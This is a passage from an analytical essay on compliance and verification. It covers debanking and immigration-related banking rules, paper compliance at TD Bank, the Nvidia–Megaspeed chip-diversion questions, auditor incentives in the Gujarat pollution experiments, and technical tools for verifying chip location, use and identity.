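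In its final report in October 2026, the OCC said that all nine of the largest national banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. It had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages from the banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). Comptroller Jonathan Gould called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. The policies are well documented, but they are weaker evidence than a count of people refused. Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives in the report and said that reputation risk is real. A bank can lose customers and staff over whom it lends to, regardless of its regulator's view.

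The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then took its own action against debanking, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* raised doubts about whether the bureau has the authority to do this.

Gould said that banks need not serve every customer but should judge each one on objective, risk-based criteria. FATF's reply in 2014 was close to this, but banks now also face a threat of penalties. The order covers only part of the problem. The bank in Minneapolis closed the money-transfer shop's account because the account lost money, not because the bank had a political objection to sending money to Somalia. The order's definition does not clearly cover that decision. A coal company is usually a large customer that other lenders may want, while the money-transfer shop has few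 alternatives and gets little help from this policy.

### Immigration status at the bank

A second order, the White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), signed on May 19, pushes banks to be more suspicious of people without legal status. It describes lending to them as a risk to the financial system and tells the Treasury to strengthen customer checks. One of the warning signs it lists for banks is a customer who lacks verified legal status and opens an account or gets credit with an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN). The IRS issues ITINs to people who have to file US taxes but cannot get a Social Security number. Many holders are in the country illegally, but others are foreign investors or relatives of visa holders.

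The order did not make banks collect citizenship information, a requirement the industry had lobbied against for months. In June the Treasury issued an advisory with 18 red flags and made it easier for banks to share information about suspected customers. "The advisory does not ask banks to become immigration officers," said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026). Immigration advocates have warned that requiring banks to collect citizenship data would push people out of the banking system.

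An optional check adds to the cost of a customer even if the bank skips it. A legal commentary on Mondaq advises that a bank may decide an ITIN holder needs no extra checks, but should document its reasons carefully and be ready to explain them. If that takes an analyst an hour at $60 and the account earns $50 a year, the bank loses money on the customer in the first year. The bank then has a financial reason to refuse ITIN holders even if nobody tells it to. There is also little evidence on lending risk. An Urban Institute study cited by ABC News estimated that lenders had issued 5,000 to 6,000 mortgages to ITIN holders, a tiny fraction of the millions issued each year.

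FinCEN proposed a rule under this order on November 17, 2026. It covers the checks banks make on the beneficial owners of companies, and WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) sets out its three changes:

- A bank would no longer have to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. FinCEN had already granted this relief, and the rule would make it permanent.
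- The rule would confirm that a bank may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it.
- A bank could no longer accept an ITIN in place of a Social Security number when it identifies an owner.

The first change should help small companies keep their accounts, since it spares the bank the cost of a check that gave it almost no new information. According to the National Law Review, the existing relief still requires a bank to check the owners when a company first becomes a customer, when new facts cast doubt on what the bank was told, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. The imaginary Northgate Tile could open a second account without naming Dana Cole again, but its odd cash deposits might still lead the bank to ask who owns it.

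The other two changes have the opposite effect on a restaurant or cleaning company whose owner has only an ITIN. They do little about hidden ownership, because a front company can name an owner with a Social Security number. They would not affect personal accounts, because the proposal covers only company owners. However, the May order also told the Treasury to consider changing the checks on individual customers.

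WilmerHale warns that Congress, state authorities or a future administration may examine why a bank asked about immigration status and whether it passed the answers to immigration officials. Mondaq's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* similarly says that, under the fair banking order, banks may face penalties from the same regulators whose requirements they followed. Asking an owner about immigration status creates a record that may later be used against the bank, but a bank that doesn't ask may have to explain itself to an examiner now. The cautious response would be to avoid small companies whose owners have no Social Security number, which the fair banking order does not clearly forbid. Comments on the proposal are due by January 19, 2027.

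## Compliance on paper

A firm can cheaply meet a duty to police its customers by refusing a customer, or by keeping the customer, filling in the forms and looking no further. The second approach is paper compliance, in which a firm carries out and documents the required procedures without getting any better at detecting or preventing wrongdoing.

### Why examiners read files

A bank examiner would like to know how many launderers got past the bank, but neither she nor the bank has that number, because a launderer who succeeds looks like any other customer. She can see whether the bank has a written programme, trained staff, a risk rating for each account and an explanation for each alert it closed, so she inspects those instead. The file on Northgate Tile, an imaginary customer, would pass even if Dana Cole, its listed owner, were only a stand-in for the real one.

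A bank that knows what examiners check has a reason to spend its money on that. Suppose 100 alerts come in each month and five concern real laundering. Thorough reviews take an analyst two hours each and catch four of the five. Quick reviews with template wording take half an hour each and catch one. At $60 an hour, the thorough reviews cost $12,000 a month and the quick ones $3,000. Both leave complete files and get the same mark from the examiner, so the bank saves $9,000 a month by doing the less effective reviews.

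The examiner could tell the two banks apart by reviewing the transactions behind the closed alerts and judging them herself. Even if she made no mistakes, she would find only four missed cases among 99 closed alerts at the quick bank and one among 96 at the thorough bank. Reviewing them all would take about 200 hours at each bank. If she sampled 20 alerts at each, she would typically find one missed case at the quick bank and none at the thorough bank, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

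### Cosmetic and symbolic compliance

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec named the problem in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). US law had come to reward companies that had internal compliance programmes. The federal sentencing guidelines, for example, reduce the fine of a convicted company that had an effective one. Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct, and she argued that courts and regulators struggle to tell a good programme from one that exists only for show. A company can therefore get the legal protection without changing what it does. She expected this to lead to too little deterrence and heavy spending on programmes that don't work. A safe harbour gives companies the same incentive to adopt a programme for show.

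The sociologist Lauren Edelman had reached a similar conclusion by studying how employers responded to US civil rights law. Her *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) argued that the law was vague about what employers had to do and that the government enforced it weakly. Employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices and writing anti-discrimination rules, which were visible evidence of good faith whether or not they changed who got hired. The staff of those offices then did much to define what compliance meant. Edelman and colleagues later studied federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly took the existence of such offices and rules as a sign of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked.

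The company Krawiec describes knows that its compliance programme is mostly for show, while the one Edelman describes may sincerely believe in its programme. A higher fine could persuade the first company to change, but the second needs somebody to show it that its procedure fails. Edelman also allowed that an office created for show can end up doing real work if it hires people who take the job seriously.

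### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to break the Bank Secrecy Act. Elements of its anti-money-laundering programme "appeared adequate on paper", according to the Justice Department's announcement (IRS, *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, 2024). The bank had policies, compliance staff and software to monitor transactions, but it chose not to run most transactions through the software. It left out all domestic automated clearing-house payments (the electronic transfers that carry wages and bills), most cheques and many other types of transaction.

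Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Nearly all of that money was presumably wages, rent and other ordinary payments, so the figure does not measure how much was criminal. The bank also added no new detection rules to its monitoring software from 2014 to late 2022, although it introduced services such as Zelle, which sends money instantly between individuals. Senior executives had imposed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets could not grow from year to year even as profits and risks did.

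Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One put more than $470 million through accounts in other people's names, mostly as large cash deposits, and gave bank employees gift cards worth over $57,000 to keep processing the transactions. A jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before the bank reported it. The third network deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia, and five bank employees helped by issuing dozens of cards.

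Other staff could see what was going on. Fortune (2024) reported that one manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." The bank told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers and let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close.

TD agreed to pay $1.89 billion to the Justice Department and about $3.1 billion in all, including penalties from its regulators. It must also keep an independent monitor for three years.

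The case is only partly about deceiving regulators. Federal examiners and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring programme, but for years ignoring them evidently cost the bank less than fixing the software. The eventual penalty was more than four times the amount the three networks moved, but it came a decade after the programme began to fall behind, so the prospect of it probably had little influence on managers whose job was to keep each year's costs flat.

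The share of transaction volume that the software examines would have exposed the gap much earlier. An examiner can calculate it from the bank's records without knowing which customers are criminals. A bank could still monitor everything badly, but this figure is much harder to fake than a policy manual.

### Megaspeed

Nvidia's checks on Megaspeed raise a similar question about the sale of finished chips. Megaspeed is a Singapore neocloud whose unit Speedmatrix lost its DayOne contracts. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed had quickly become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It was formerly 7Road International, which the outlet describes as a Chinese gaming company with state ties.

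In December 2026 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, said that Megaspeed had raised no "red flags" in Nvidia's customer review, although Megaspeed had no revenue and its ownership was unclear (The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review*, 2026). A bank would ask a new business customer about revenue and ownership before almost anything else. Under export rules, sellers are expected to follow up warning signs, but their own staff initially decide what counts as one. The employers Edelman studied had the same freedom to define discrimination policy for themselves.

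The US government began investigating before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

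Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in early December 2026 that Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence that chips had been diverted to anyone the rules bar. Some equipment was still in boxes, and Teter stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team look inside some of them, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," Huang said in written testimony.

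Journalists have since tested Nvidia's account against other records. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's main findings:

- In November 2025, five months after the ban, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia, according to that country's trade records.
- Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, and it was 50,000 too low.
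- Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Nvidia says its ban on sales and shipments has stayed in place since June 2025, except for parts and replacements that the Commerce Department allowed. It declined to comment to Bloomberg on the two operators. The import records don't show who sold the chips, and a hardware partner might have been delivering stock it already held.

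In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. If Jensen Huang's testimony is right, a customer had seemed reluctant to open some boxes five months earlier. Nvidia may have seen inside them in the meantime, and in December 2025 it said that it had checked more warehouses, without giving a number of chips. Still, a finding of no diversion is only as reliable as the search behind it. A visit also shows only where a chip is on one day, not who is using it remotely or where it will be a month later.

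On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang. Shipping those chips to China without a US licence has always been illegal. Bloomberg's evidence included loan documents in which one of the companies pledged a rack of 72 chips as collateral and gave its serial number, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The documents are strong evidence that restricted chips reached China, because a borrower has little reason to invent a serial number for a lender that can inspect the rack. They do not show that the chips came from Megaspeed, though Nvidia could presumably trace the serial number to the first buyer.

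No authority has publicly found that Megaspeed diverted chips. BIS put it and six other companies on the Entity List in late November 2026 because of a "significant risk" of diversion, but did not state in the rule that diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. By then, prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed. The company says verifiable evidence does not support the reports about it, that Alice Huang left in August 2025, and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

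A seller is badly placed to be the main inspector of its best buyer. Nvidia, for example, had commercial reasons not to look too hard at a large customer.

Megaspeed is one of several suspected routes. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Fortune (2026) reported that they include a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is a small fraction of the amount prosecutors allege, which suggests that people outside the trade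 can confirm little of it.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to get honest checks comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose its auditor and negotiated and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this system.

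The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements shortly after the auditor's visit. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Their factories then cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories, and the dirtiest factories cut the most.

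Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new one. So the problem was who hired and paid them, and replacing dishonest auditors with other people on the same terms would have achieved little. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

If a chip designer hires the packager whose transistor count the foundry relies on, the packager is in much the same position as Gujarat's old auditors. Nvidia's conflict of interest with Megaspeed was worse, because it stood to lose the price of the chips and not just an inspection fee. BIS could appoint the inspectors of overseas data centres, pay them from a levy on exporters and send its own staff to recount the chips at a random sample of sites. Journalists did a rough version of this recount when they asked data centre operators whether they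 held any Megaspeed hardware.

Back-checks work when an inspector can repeat the measurement, as with a chimney's smoke or a count of chips. Nobody can revisit a cash deposit and measure whether it came from drugs. For banks, a regulator could instead test the process with planted cases, as Findley and colleagues did with their invented consultants. Undercover staff might make a run of deposits just under $10,000 and see whether the bank raises an alert. Banks would object to having analysts investigate fake criminals, but a few dozen tests a year would take little of the analysts' time.

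The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory, so owners had reason to fear an honest report. TD's examiners were already giving the bank accurate but unwelcome reports, and better auditors would not have helped if no penalty followed.

### "Significant or systemic"

US regulators now want to give less weight to paperwork. In April 2026 FinCEN and three banking regulators proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes, and the Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July. Banks would have to build FinCEN's national priorities into their risk assessments and concentrate their resources on higher-risk customers and activities. According to Morrison Foerster, the Federal Reserve would focus its supervision and enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. The other agencies proposed similar rules.

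If examiners criticize a bank as readily for a missing signature as for a missed money launderer, the bank will focus on signatures, which are easier to get right, and will file reports defensively. A regulator that forgives small honest mistakes gives analysts more time for the alerts that matter. Congress asked for this shift in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which says that banks should direct more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones.

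Some experimental evidence supports letting inspectors concentrate on the worst offenders. In a second Gujarat study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at some factories but made the regulator choose the extra visits at random. Compliance barely improved. Their model, fitted to the experiment, suggests that the regulator's own targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They also found that the regulator had poor information about who was polluting, and that better measurement would have cut emissions further.

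Bank examiners have the same weakness, which is the main reason to worry about the proposals. A risk-based programme starts from a risk assessment that the bank writes itself. A bank that wants to spend little can rate its customers as low risk and document the reasons carefully. Krawiec would see this as the firm interpreting an open-ended rule to suit itself.

It is also hard to tell at the time whether a failure is technical or systemic. In TD's largest laundering case, employees left the depositor's name off the required cash reports. On a single report this was just a blank field, but repeated across $470 million in deposits, it hid the launderer. Each year's decision to postpone a software upgrade at TD might also have looked immaterial on its own. Examiners who may act only on systemic failures have to prove a pattern first, and they would normally discover that pattern through small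 findings.

Regulators still punish serious violations. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a securities broker under the Bank Secrecy Act. The firm had paid $14.5 million in FinCEN's only previous action against it. But large fines come after the damage is done, and lighter routine examinations leave fewer chances to catch problems while they are small.

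I think the proposals are right to stop penalizing trivial errors, but regulators should keep collecting records of them, and should test a random sample of each bank's low-risk ratings against the underlying transactions. That would preserve evidence of a pattern without penalizing banks for every blank field.

The instruction to concentrate on higher-risk customers could also hurt some honest ones. Reviewing the money-transfer shop in Minneapolis already costs its bank more than the account brings in. If the bank has to move analysts from low-risk accounts to accounts like the shop's, keeping the shop will cost even more, unless examiners also accept that some customers in a high-risk category may need only a short review.

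## What verification technology would change

Most of the checks described so far depend on what a customer tells the firm, such as who owns the company or why it wants 1,000 chips. Verification technology would replace some of those statements with evidence the customer can't easily fake. Each tool establishes only one kind of fact, though. Location verification can show that a chip is in Malaysia, for example, but not whether a company in Beijing is renting it.

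*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks that the US government could put in place in about a year. The table gives some of its ratings, which are judgments, not test results.

| Check | Fact it would establish | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer checks on the buyer's ownership | Identity | Medium | Low |
| Visit to the data centre | Location | High | High |
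| Live video of the data centre | Location | Medium | Fairly high |
| Chip that answers a timed signal | Location | High | Low |
| Comparing the stated use with the customer's line of business | Use | Low | Low |
| Audit of how much computing power a provider supplies | Amount of use | Medium | Fairly high |

### Proving one thing about a person

The simplest tool for verifying identity is an official record that somebody has already checked. In November 2025 Britain began requiring company directors and owners to prove their identity to its companies register, while the United States has ended its ownership register for domestic companies. The British check confirms only that the named person exists and agreed to the filing, so Dana Cole, the cousin who might sign for Northgate Tile, would pass it with her own passport.

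Digital credentials make a record harder to forge and can let people reveal less of it. Suppose an AI company must exclude foreign nationals, as Anthropic had to in June 2026. A passport office could turn each detail about a person, such as name, birth date and citizenship, into a code called a hash, mixing a random number into each so that nobody can guess the original. It would sign the list of hashes. The person's phone would send the company the signed list, the citizenship entry and its random number. The company could recompute the hash, find it on the list and check the signature. It would learn that the person is a citizen without learning their name or birth date or contacting the passport office. Mobile driver's licences already use this method.

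The signed list looks the same each time, so two companies that compared their records could recognize the same person. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Google began adding such proofs to its digital wallet in 2025, for age checks. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026.

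Sellers of AI models rely on noticing when many accounts belong to one person, and too much privacy would prevent that. A credential can solve this by producing a fixed code for each seller. A person would always have the same code at Anthropic and a different one at OpenAI, so Anthropic could limit each person to one account without knowing who anyone is. A reseller running 20,000 fraudulent accounts would then need the credentials of 20,000 people. Those are much harder to get than 20,000 email addresses, but people do lend their identities, and thieves sometimes steal them.

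### E-Verify

American employers already use a tool of this kind, E-Verify, a federal system that checks whether a new hire may work in the United States. Some states and most federal contracts require it, and elsewhere it is mostly voluntary. The employer enters the worker's details, and software compares them with Social Security and immigration records, usually within seconds. If the details don't match, the worker can contest the result, and the employer may not fire the worker over the mismatch while the challenge is pending.

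The research company Westat evaluated E-Verify for the government in 2009, using checks from the previous year. It estimated that about 6% of the workers checked were unauthorized and that the system wrongly cleared 54% of them, with a plausible range of 37% to 64%. The system also wrongly flagged about 0.7% of authorized workers. At these rates, among 1,000 new hires, E-Verify would flag about 29 unauthorized workers and clear 33, and would also flag seven authorized workers. Four out of five flags were right, mainly because unauthorized workers were far more common among new hires than launderers are among bank customers.

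The estimate of missed workers is less certain than the others because an unauthorized worker whom the system clears looks like an authorized one. Westat attributed most of the misses to borrowed or stolen identities. E-Verify could confirm that a name and number belonged to someone with permission to work, but not that the worker was that person. The government has since added photographs for some documents, which helps only if the employer compares the faces.

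Wrongful flags became rarer as the government corrected its records. Westat later estimated that about 0.3% of authorized workers were wrongly flagged in fiscal 2009. At that rate, 40 million checks a year would still wrongly flag about 120,000 people. Foreign-born workers were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and in 2010 GAO pointed to people with several surnames, which agencies may record differently. Some employers also broke the programme's rules by checking applicants before hiring them or restricting the work of people contesting a result.

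Even with so many misses, the system changed the labour market. After Arizona made it mandatory for employers in 2008, the economists Sarah Bohn, Magnus Lofstrom and Steven Raphael found that Hispanic noncitizens, many of them unauthorized, fell noticeably as a share of the state's population compared with similar states. Pia Orrenius and Madeline Zavodny found that state mandates cut the hourly earnings of Mexican men who were probably unauthorized by about 8%. Some workers moved into self-employment, where no employer runs the check. An imperfect check can therefore make wrongdoing less rewarding without revealing most of the wrongdoers, and part of the activity moves to places the check doesn't reach.

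### Timing a chip's reply

A chip's location is easier to verify than a person's identity, because physics limits how fast a signal can travel. A modern AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key that it can use to identify itself. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

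No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300,000 km a second. In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 km a second. The signal has to go both ways, so the distance is at most half of the speed multiplied by the time. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km through fibre

If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not on the Chinese mainland or the island of Hainan, which is more than 1,900 km away. The chip could still be almost anywhere in Malaysia. The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove little, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. To rule out China, the chip would have to reply within about 0.9 milliseconds, including any time it spent signing the number, because the server can't distinguish a millisecond of computing from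 another 150 km of distance.

Delay therefore gives only the chip's maximum distance from a server. Using several servers can narrow the area, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes using each server's past measurements to estimate the chip's most likely location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the precision relatively low. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia.

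Locating a chip only roughly also protects its owner's privacy, and a chip could reveal even less. In the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a chip with a secure processor measures its own distance from a server, possibly without identifying itself. It then proves only that it is in a permitted area, much as a credential can prove a person's citizenship without revealing their name.

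Developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. They acknowledge that evaders could distort the delays or compromise a landmark server. Extra delay can only make a chip look farther from every server. An unusually fast connection could make it look closer, but only if the verifier has assumed ordinary fibre speeds, so the 1,500 km limit is safer than the 1,000 km one. Even that limit holds only if the key stays inside the chip and the server has not been compromised. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many servers near countries with a high risk of diversion and keeping a register of where each chip should be.

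### Boxes, stickers and recalls

A chip can respond only when it is running and connected, so the method can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. It would not have helped with the Megaspeed equipment that Nvidia's team found still in boxes. If a chip doesn't respond, the owner may have switched it off for repairs or sent it to Shanghai, so someone would have to investigate.

Human inspectors can open a box, but they can also be fooled. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a quick screening, then switching on some chips to check their keys, since a sticker is much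 easier to copy than a key.

Another proposal is to pick chips at random and require the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a data centre had diverted 200 of the 2,000 chips it should hold, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time. If only 1% were missing, the chance would be about 18%, so the method is better at detecting large-scale smuggling than small thefts.

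Removing chips for inspection may inconvenience data centres more than Avellar and Grunewald expect. They argue that data centres already swap out faulty chips, citing a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% needed replacement each year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips replaces nine a year. A single request for 20 would raise that year's total to 29, though BIS could lend replacements while it checks them.

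### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional fleet-monitoring software that data centre owners can install. It estimates a chip's location by exchanging signals with Nvidia's servers, starting with the Blackwell generation, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software is unlikely to catch smugglers, because they can choose not to install it.

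On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make neoclouds outside the United States use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold, and that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Nvidia can enforce the requirement by withholding the next shipment, which matters a great deal to a neocloud that wants to grow but less to a front company that already has its chips.

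Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to prohibited destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act had not become law by December 5.

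The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. However, its decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later supports Foster's account.

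Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a "chip security mechanism", which could be periodic visits to the buyer's site instead of timed signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things beforehand. If the department chose scheduled visits alone, exporters could comply fully and learn very little.

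Opponents also fear that location reporting could let someone switch a chip off remotely. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the text rules out reading it as a requirement for a backdoor or kill switch. That may not reassure foreign buyers. Tom's Hardware reported that China's main cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about the verification functions. A Chinese customer with a licence may prefer a domestic chip to one that an American company can locate.

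### What the chips are doing

The provider knows where Harbour Vision's 1,000 rented chips are, because it keeps them in its own building in Malaysia. It still needs to know whether Harbour Vision is using them to analyse camera footage, as it claims, or to train a language model for someone else.

Power and network data offer some clues about whether a customer is training a model or using one to answer users' requests. During training, thousands of chips work on the same step, exchange their results and start the next step together, so their power use tends to rise and fall in unison for weeks. Chips that answer users' requests are busier during the users' day than at night, and they exchange less data with one another. A provider can measure all of this without reading a customer's files.

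Researchers at MIT published labelled records of this kind in 2022 and challenged others to identify the type of AI model from readings of the chips' activity. But the people who ran those jobs were not trying to disguise them, and a customer that expects a check can change its pattern of work. Training is also harder to tell apart from ordinary use now that companies train models partly by having them answer large numbers of questions. The November rule's exemption for recommender systems would be the hardest part to apply, because a provider would have to distinguish one kind of training from another. If a reading doesn't fit the customer's description, the provider has good reason to ask questions but weak grounds for cutting the customer off.

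Attestation could provide stronger evidence. When a chip starts up, it can compute a hash of the software it has loaded and sign the hash with its key. Anyone with a list of hashes of approved software can then check whether this one is on it. The method works well for confirming that a customer runs a known program, but it gives no useful information about an unknown one. A hash of Harbour Vision's private code would match no entry on the list.

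*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether secure hardware can reliably attest to the data a chip is processing. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this problem for AI training. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model as it learned, and the developer would keep a record of the training. An inspector could later use that record to rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check that the results matched the fingerprints. The developer would have to show its data and code to the inspector, but not to the cloud provider or the public.

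Honest customers can use these methods to prove a claim, so a rule could put the burden of proof on them, as the foundry rule does. It could require a company that wanted the recommender exemption for 5,000 chips to run attested software on them, while the company's other chips would remain subject to the limit. This would be much more reliable than the company's own description of its work, but someone would have to approve each new version of the software, and recommender companies update theirs frequently.

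Without attestation, confidential computing reduces what a provider can see, because it encrypts a customer's work so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but it also helps customers who want to hide misuse. The provider can still see power use and network data, but it can't inspect the code even when it has grounds for suspicion. A provider could offer confidential computing to large customers only if they attest to what they run.

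### Comparing notes

Northgate Tile's payment to a trader in Hong Kong looks only odd to its own bank, but it would look like part of a laundering network to anyone who could see that forty newly formed tile, flower and furniture companies at six banks had paid the same trader.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, tested this in Project Aurora, published in 2023. Researchers created artificial payment data that included laundering schemes across banks and countries. They compared rule-based monitoring by each bank alone with methods that traced networks of payments across institutions while protecting customers' data with encryption and similar techniques. The combined methods detected up to three times as much laundering and cut false alerts by up to 80%. Because the researchers designed the schemes themselves, the results are stronger evidence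 of sharing's potential than of how it would perform at real banks. If real banks achieved an 80% cut, the 4,995 false alerts in the running example would fall to 999, and about one alert in 12 would be right.

Singapore's central bank put a narrower version into practice in April 2024 with COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can share information about a business customer that shows several warning signs. It focuses on shell companies, trade finance and the financing of weapons programmes. Sharing creates a new risk for honest customers, since one bank's suspicion could lead all six to close a company's accounts. Singapore therefore requires each bank to do its own assessment and let the customer explain before closing an account.

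Five Dutch banks tried broader data pooling in 2020, when they founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to search their combined payments for money laundering, with customers' names replaced by codes. The Dutch data protection authority warned that a proposed law to extend the scheme would amount to mass surveillance of bank customers. The EU then adopted anti-money-laundering rules in 2024 that left too little room for pooling on that scale, and the banks wound the project down. COSMIC shares data about customers who already look suspicious, whereas the Dutch system needed all customers' data to identify the suspicious ones. This makes broad pooling more powerful, but it also exposes far more innocent people.

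Cloud providers have no similar way to notice a Chinese laboratory that splits its orders among them to stay under the November rule's limit. Nvidia may be collecting the information that would reveal this by accident. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), relaying The Information, reports that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips. If the lists are honest, Nvidia could notice the same name on ten providers' lists, which no government agency can do. But Nvidia also profits from every chip those providers buy, so BIS would be better placed to add up the lists.

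### Fewer false alerts

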